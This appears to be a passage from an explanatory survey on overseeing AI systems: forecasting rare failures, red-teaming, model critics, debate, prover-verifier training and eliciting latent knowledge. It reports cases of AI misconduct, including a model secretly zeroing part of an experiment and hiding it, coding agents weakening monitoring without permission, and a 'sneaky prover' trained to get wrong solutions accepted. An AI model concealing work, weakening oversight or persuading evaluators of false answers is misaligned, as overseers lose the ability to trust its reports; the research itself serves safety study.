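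People were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. To check whether the changes had just made the images less clear, the researchers also flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image. People did better on these versions, so the specific pattern mattered. In another test, people chose between two labels, neither of which was correct. An image of an airplane might contain changes meant to make models label it a dog. People then chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

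The alterations generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time to look. Even the one- to two-second clips in Christiano and colleagues' study lasted much longer than 63 milliseconds. The experiment is good evidence that people and vision models share some weaknesses, but weak evidence that an adversarial search will mislead a careful evaluator. More time solves the problem of haste, but it helps much less with polished answers, which misled programmers who had ten minutes to check them.

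Elsayed and colleagues also point out that mistakes are hard to define for an altered image, because it is no longer a photograph of a real scene and its correct label isn't obvious. They assume that the original photograph's label is still correct after a small change.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers may be able to tell that a rare failure is likely in deployment without first finding an example of it. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a prompt that looks safe after one answer may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment.

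The forecast relies on a pattern among the riskiest prompts. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest 1 in n prompts, then −log p tends to fall as a power of n. In the made-up example below, −log p halves each time n grows tenfold.

| Riskiest prompts | −log p | Elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 0.00001% | Measured |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
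| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably find nothing wrong. But the pattern predicts that about one prompt in 100,000 will produce the behavior more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in each test. In one set of experiments, they forecast whether models would reveal dangerous information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast that is too low can make a model look safe. Across all test sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

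They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different descriptions of its job and personality, then had it answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no description in the small test had made such an answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

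The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift, and they note that people may adapt their prompts or use models in new settings. The largest deployments in their experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test. A forecast also covers only failures that the developer can define and measure.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, propose estimating the total probability of inputs that make a model behave badly, instead of finding such inputs and training on them. In principle, this estimate could reveal a risk of failure even if no search had found an example. They tested the idea on a much simpler target, a single token as the model's output.

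Other methods make rare behavior more common so researchers can study it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* exaggerates the difference between a model before and after training, which can reveal side effects that ordinary tests miss. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates failure rates for Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, by mixing its predictions with those of a second model and extrapolating.

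Methods like these work best when the modified model fails in the same way as the original, much as Uesato and colleagues needed weak and finished agents to fail alike. A commenter on the Qwen method gave an example in which the original model occasionally insults people with one word, while the second model tends to use another. Adding more of the second model makes only the second model's word more common, so the extrapolation is a poor guide to the original's insults and can greatly underestimate how often they occur.

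### Searches limited to realistic prompts

Jones and colleagues point out that an optimized search may find behavior too rare ever to occur in use, and may also miss common failures because it looks in the wrong place. A realism constraint is meant to reduce the first kind of error.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used such a constraint in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior in open-weight models. It also calculated a lower bound on how often and how strongly the responses match a written description of that behavior.

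A lower bound on a model's failure rate can show that a problem exists, but it can't rule one out, because the true rate may be higher. The bound also applies only to the prompts tested. If a prompt produces dangerous advice in 5% of responses, developers still need to know how often people write similar prompts.

The constraint restricts the prompts but not the responses, so it is much less likely to hide failures than a filter that keeps only natural-looking behavior. If an ordinary question leads to a bizarre answer, the evaluator sees something the model really does.

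Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) uses automated search to catalog more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in leading open-weight models. Some are fairly harmless, such as making up a user's name, while others are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. The number of patterns shows that a model can seem well behaved in everyday use and still have many failures that a search can find, though it doesn't measure how often users encounter them.

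### What a realism rule removes

A realism rule needs a standard for ordinary use, and that standard can differ greatly depending on which sample of real use it comes from. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for severe misconduct in two collections of coding sessions. In the SWE-chat collection, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. In 3,671 transcripts from Transluce, the rate rounded to 0.0%. A developer who treated the Transluce transcripts as typical would have concluded that agents almost never do this.

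Automatic measures of realism have a similar weakness. They usually score an input by how likely it is under a model of past data. An input can score low because it is impossible, because it is rare, or because it is new and will soon be common. A message of random symbols, a confused message from someone having a stroke, and the output of a software tool released next month could all score low. Removing the random symbols does little harm, but a system should handle the other two well.

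Researchers disagree about how far tests should depart from ordinary conditions. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives AI agents a safe tool that always fails and a harmful one that works, then increases the pressure to finish the task. It finds that agents choose harmful tools more often under pressure. Few real tasks are arranged like this, but a safe option can fail in practice. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) avoids strong nudges in its scenarios, citing earlier work in which bad behavior was rare under realistic conditions and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

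Testing ordinary behavior and searching for failures are both useful if researchers interpret the results correctly. In a constructed scenario described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Anthropic treats such results as early warnings rather than evidence of real incidents. They show what a model can do under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

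### When failures on unnatural inputs matter

Whether a failure on an unnatural input matters depends mainly on who or what will choose the inputs later. If ordinary users choose them without trying to cause a failure, and their requests resemble past ones, a failure's frequency is a good guide to how much it matters, so a failure that requires a string of symbols nobody would type is a low priority. If someone is looking for failures, rarity in ordinary use provides little protection. It also provides little protection against a reward model's mistakes during training.

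An unnatural query can also reveal a real danger, as the impossible jumps in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task revealed the trap. A strange failure may have the same cause as a realistic one. Suppose a hospital robot drives into a person in a simulation with a bright purple floor. If it did so because it ignores people who stand still, the same thing could happen on a gray floor. Researchers can change the color and run the simulation again. If the robot still hits the person, they have a realistic failure that evaluators can judge easily. If it doesn't, the color probably mattered, though the robot may still fail to notice some other people who stand still. A few successful runs on gray floors can't rule that out, just as random testing of 36 humanoid agents without a fall didn't show that they would never fall.

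## Helping evaluators, or learning from the cases they can judge

A search for failures often turns up behavior that people misjudge, such as a program with a bug they would miss. Developers can either give evaluators enough help to judge these cases well, or train only on cases that people already judge well and rely on the model to generalize to the rest.

### Critiques that point out flaws

Checking a claimed flaw is often easier than finding one. Someone buying a used car might never look behind the rear wheel, but if a mechanic mentions rust there, the buyer can look and see it. Model-written critiques could help evaluators in the same way by pointing to a specific problem in an answer.

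*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Labelers listed as many flaws as they could find, and half of them also saw eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, and those with critiques took only slightly longer.

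The writers of these misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid, and 71% of the assisted ones. The proportion of false alarms was therefore similar, but their number rose because people with help made more criticisms overall. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

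Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect that an answer had a flaw with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed in larger models. A model may therefore be able to detect flaws that its critiques never mention.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to a more realistic task, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written. They used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so they could later tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse, probably because people disagreed more about critiques when they had no known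 bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than they did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They raised invented or trivial problems less often than CriticGPT did by itself, but more often than unassisted contractors.

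Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF. The best setting depends on how well evaluators check the critic's reports. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but also reports an imaginary bug in 30 of the other 90. An evaluator who believes every report will mark down 8 bad programs and 30 good ones, while one who recognizes 90% of the false reports will mark down the same 8 but only 3 good ones.

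The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater looked at the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have believed a false critique. Still, the result suggests that a single rater misses many flaws.

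McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved judgments in that study. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and they warned that critics could give evaluators new, consistent biases. Consistent mistakes damage a reward model more than other kinds do.

The controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the form of the help matters. Plain evidence helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, but they trusted verdicts too much. A critique that quotes the faulty line is closer to plain evidence than to a verdict. Shi and colleagues' participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes even when their overall accuracy rose, so studies of critics should report both measures.

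### Debate

If a critic can mislead people, a second AI system can point out the critic's mistakes. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one wins. Each system is rewarded for winning, which gives it an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Debate is meant to turn a judgment that is too hard for a person into a much smaller one. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the person can check one step but not all 1,024. Each system states what it thinks the result is after step 512. If they agree, the disputed step must be in the second half of the calculation, and if they don't, it must be in the first half. After ten rounds of halving, one disputed step is left, and the person checks it.

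This works if the dispute breaks down into small steps, the person judges the last one correctly, and at least one of the systems can locate the error. If both systems miss the same bug, neither will point it out. A dishonest system might also make an argument so tangled that its opponent can detect a flaw but not locate it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that early tests of debate had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people didn't make judges more accurate when time was short. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models trained only to be persuasive could still help non-expert judges.

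Most of these studies used questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters had an advantage because they had the text and could settle many points by quoting it. These results are therefore weaker evidence about whether debate would help someone judge a system that reasons better than they do.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can train the model to give answers that are easier to check, instead of helping the evaluator with difficult ones. Kirchner and colleagues call such answers legible. This differs from legible robot motion, which only makes the robot's goal clear.

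In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model got better at math, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had before the model received this training.

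To prevent this, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover played two roles. As a helpful prover it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and as a sneaky prover it tried to get wrong solutions accepted. Training alternated between two phases:

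1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those the prover had produced in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to convince the new verifier in both roles.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round became training data for the next, so the sneaky prover had to keep finding new ones.

The reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average for that problem. A solution from the helpful prover that scored half a point above average earned 0.5 if it was correct and −0.5 if it was wrong. The sneaky prover's rewards had the opposite signs. Any solution with a below-average score earned −1, even if the prover had done what its role required. A correct but unconvincing solution could therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues found that this worked better than a reward that put correctness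 first.

After several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy for people to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a shortfall researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for correctness-only training, which would mean the original model started at around 40%.

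The evidence that people became harder to fool is weaker. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, because its mistakes became more subtle. If this result is right, the method makes honest solutions easier to check but also produces a model that is good at writing misleading ones. The verifier learned to resist these tricks through rounds of training that the people didn't get.

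The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiments. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. On grade-school math, the solver got 57.0% of answers right and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their version of the original method got only 22.3%, though they note that its model couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

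They didn't test whether people could judge the translations more accurately. A translated solution also needn't describe how the solver found its answer. That is acceptable in math, where a proof is valid regardless of how it was found. It would be a more serious problem if the evaluator wanted to know why an agent took an action.

Prover-verifier training also requires a known correct answer for each training problem. Without one, the verifier can't learn which solutions are wrong, and the prover is rewarded only for being convincing, as Wen and colleagues' language models were. Developers can train on math and hope that the clear style carries over to questions without known answers, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset, so they couldn't test whether it does.

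### What a proof checker leaves for people to judge

Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, gives mathematics a verifier that is much harder to fool than a small language model. For example, if an AI system found a faster algorithm for a math problem that an encryption method relies on, Lean could check the proof that the algorithm works.

Evaluators would no longer have to look for mistakes in the proof, but they would still have to work out what the result meant for the encryption people use. The proof might show that the algorithm solves the problem in quasi-polynomial time, which grows more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger but can still be enormous. For example, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps runs in quasi-polynomial time, and for n = 1,024 it takes 2^100, or about 10^30, steps.

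That growth rate alone wouldn't show whether the encryption was safe at the key sizes people use, or whether someone could improve the attack. Lean could verify the theorem, but experts would have to use their judgment to forecast how the attack would develop and decide whether to replace the encryption.

### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

Even with critics and proof checkers, some cases will remain too hard for evaluators. Developers could leave those out of the training data if models learned enough from the easier ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization, and they have tested it with several meanings of "hard".

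Two influential studies from 2024 had fairly encouraging results. Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Sun and colleagues used human judgments of difficulty. They found that a model fine-tuned on easy tasks didn't necessarily do well on harder ones, but a reward model trained on easy tasks could still score answers to harder ones. This matters for RLHF because the reward model has to score cases that evaluators haven't judged.

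Later results were less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined a hard question as one that language models tend to get wrong. They took results from thousands of models on six sets of questions and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, using this formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

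It has the same form as the softmax formula for comparing two clips, with ability and difficulty in place of the two rewards.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group, and tested it on the others. Models did best on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and training sometimes made a model worse. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve models across the whole range. Some of the groups were very small, with only about 76 questions in a tenth of one set, so a lack of data may explain part of the weak generalization.

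They also found that human measures of difficulty correlate weakly with difficulty for models. The strongest rank correlation was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length in one math dataset, and most were close to zero. This mismatch also affected the studies that dropped difficult preference pairs.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, a 2026 paper, "hard" means a larger version of the same problem. The researchers trained models on problems based on small graphs (networks of points and connections) and tested them on larger graphs. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning helped on the larger graphs. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. A larger problem in a familiar form can therefore be easier for a model than a small one in an unfamiliar form.

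*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested very easy and very hard problems in distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher. One student trained on grade-school math, and another on problems rated above 8 on a 1-to-9 difficulty scale. Both generally did worse than students trained on a varied mix. A developer who keeps only the easiest cases may lose useful variety as well as difficulty.

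These results support training on cases somewhat easier than the ones that matter, but not on only the easiest. They are limited as evidence about human evaluators because researchers scored the hard questions against known answers, which means somebody could already judge them. None of these experiments had evaluators who were reliably wrong about the hard cases, which is when developers would most need generalization to work.

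### The truth and what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu argued that a model can learn the wrong thing even if every training answer is correct. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions, and developers train part of it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train that part only on simple situations, in which people can tell what happened.

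The developers want a model that reports what it knows, but they could get one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | What a person believes | Model that reports the truth | Model that predicts human opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | It's gone | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
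| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | It's there | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training data contains only cases like those in the first two rows, so both models get every answer right. No amount of similar data will distinguish them, because they would score the same on every example. The models differ only in the last row, which the developers left out because people judge it wrongly.

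Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If evaluators get 50 of 10,000 answers wrong, a model that reports the truth disagrees with 50 labels, while a perfect predictor of human opinion disagrees with none, so training would favor the predictor. Removing the cases people get wrong is useful, but at best it makes the two models fit the labels equally well.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu think a system could plausibly learn to translate what it already knows into words, rather than become the model that predicts opinion. But they argue that the training data provides no reason to expect this, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

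Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model reads weather reports that list temperature, rain and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly reward a correct answer. They can only check answers about things they observe. A model can answer those questions perfectly by imitating how people evaluate answers, and then, when asked about the sun, report what people would conclude instead of its own best guess.

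According to the theorem, training feedback that depends only on a model's behavior can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest models are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

### Adding cases that fool people

The most direct reply is to train on some cases that fool evaluators but have known answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider asking a trusted person to tamper with the vault and then label the result. McAleese and colleagues' contractors did something similar when they inserted bugs and recorded their locations. In these cases, a model that predicts what an ordinary observer would believe gets some answers wrong, unlike a truthful model.

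However, a model could learn to predict a better-informed person's answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The trusted person exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A model that simulates someone checking all hundred would answer correctly. But it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, even if the system that planned the attack had information about it.

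AI assistance helps in the same limited way. Critics or debaters could teach people about more kinds of attack, which would add cases to the training data and rule out models that predict what less-informed people would believe. Training could still produce a model that predicts what people would believe with the best available help. That model would be much better, because it would be wrong only about things that people couldn't discover even with help. But those things might include the most dangerous plans of a system that knows more than its evaluators do.

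### Favoring honest models in other ways

Developers could also add a preference for models that are simpler or use less computation. This might favor reporting the truth, because the model already has information about what happened and doesn't have to simulate a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that simulating the person may become simpler as the system grows, because the system's information can become harder to translate into human terms while the simulated person stays the same size.

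They were more hopeful about penalizing computation. The system has already worked out what happened, so an honest model may be able to look up the answer, while a model that predicts human opinion has to reason through the video as a person would. The penalty could therefore favor honesty if the training questions were demanding enough, though they couldn't show how to ensure that.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, which rewards models whose answers vary more when the system's internal state changes. A dishonest model could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit what people can see.

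### Looking inside the model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether they could find the truth in a model's internal activity when its answers were wrong. They trained models to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes if the name was Bob. In one task, the model had to say whether a sum was right. With Bob in the prompt, it accepted only sums whose first digit was one too high.

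The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. They tested the probes on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The hard questions were the most difficult quarter of each dataset. The measure of difficulty depended on the task; for addition, it was the size of the smaller number.

The score was the chance that a probe rated a random true statement above a random false one. The average score was 53% for probes trained on Bob's wrong answers and 87% for probes trained on correct ones. The best method closed 75% of this gap, for a score of about 79%, even though its training included no hard questions and none with Bob in the prompt. The same method closed only 40% of the gap on a set of science questions.

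This is encouraging because the training data was ambiguous. With Alice in the prompt, the truth matched the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. Most of what the probes learned tracked the truth.

But the training data did rule out Bob's mistakes. Bob's rule gives wrong answers to easy sums too, so a probe that had learned that rule would have failed in training. In the vault example, by contrast, human opinion matches the truth in every training case. The experiment shows that a probe can separate the truth from a model's own output, but not that it can separate the truth from what people would believe.

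The easy-to-hard experiments leave the same question open. A model that does well on hard math after training on easy math might be working out the true answer, or it might be predicting what a good mathematician would say. Both approaches give the same answers on questions that mathematicians can answer. High scores are therefore good evidence that the model's ability extends beyond its training data, but weak evidence about what it will do when the experts are wrong.

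Wen and colleagues' reading task could provide a better test. Researchers could train a reward model only on questions that people judge correctly in three minutes, then test it on questions where most of those people choose the same wrong answer. If the model also chose that wrong answer, it would probably have learned to predict their opinion. If it chose the right one, it might have learned to identify correct answers, or only to predict the opinion of someone with more time to read.
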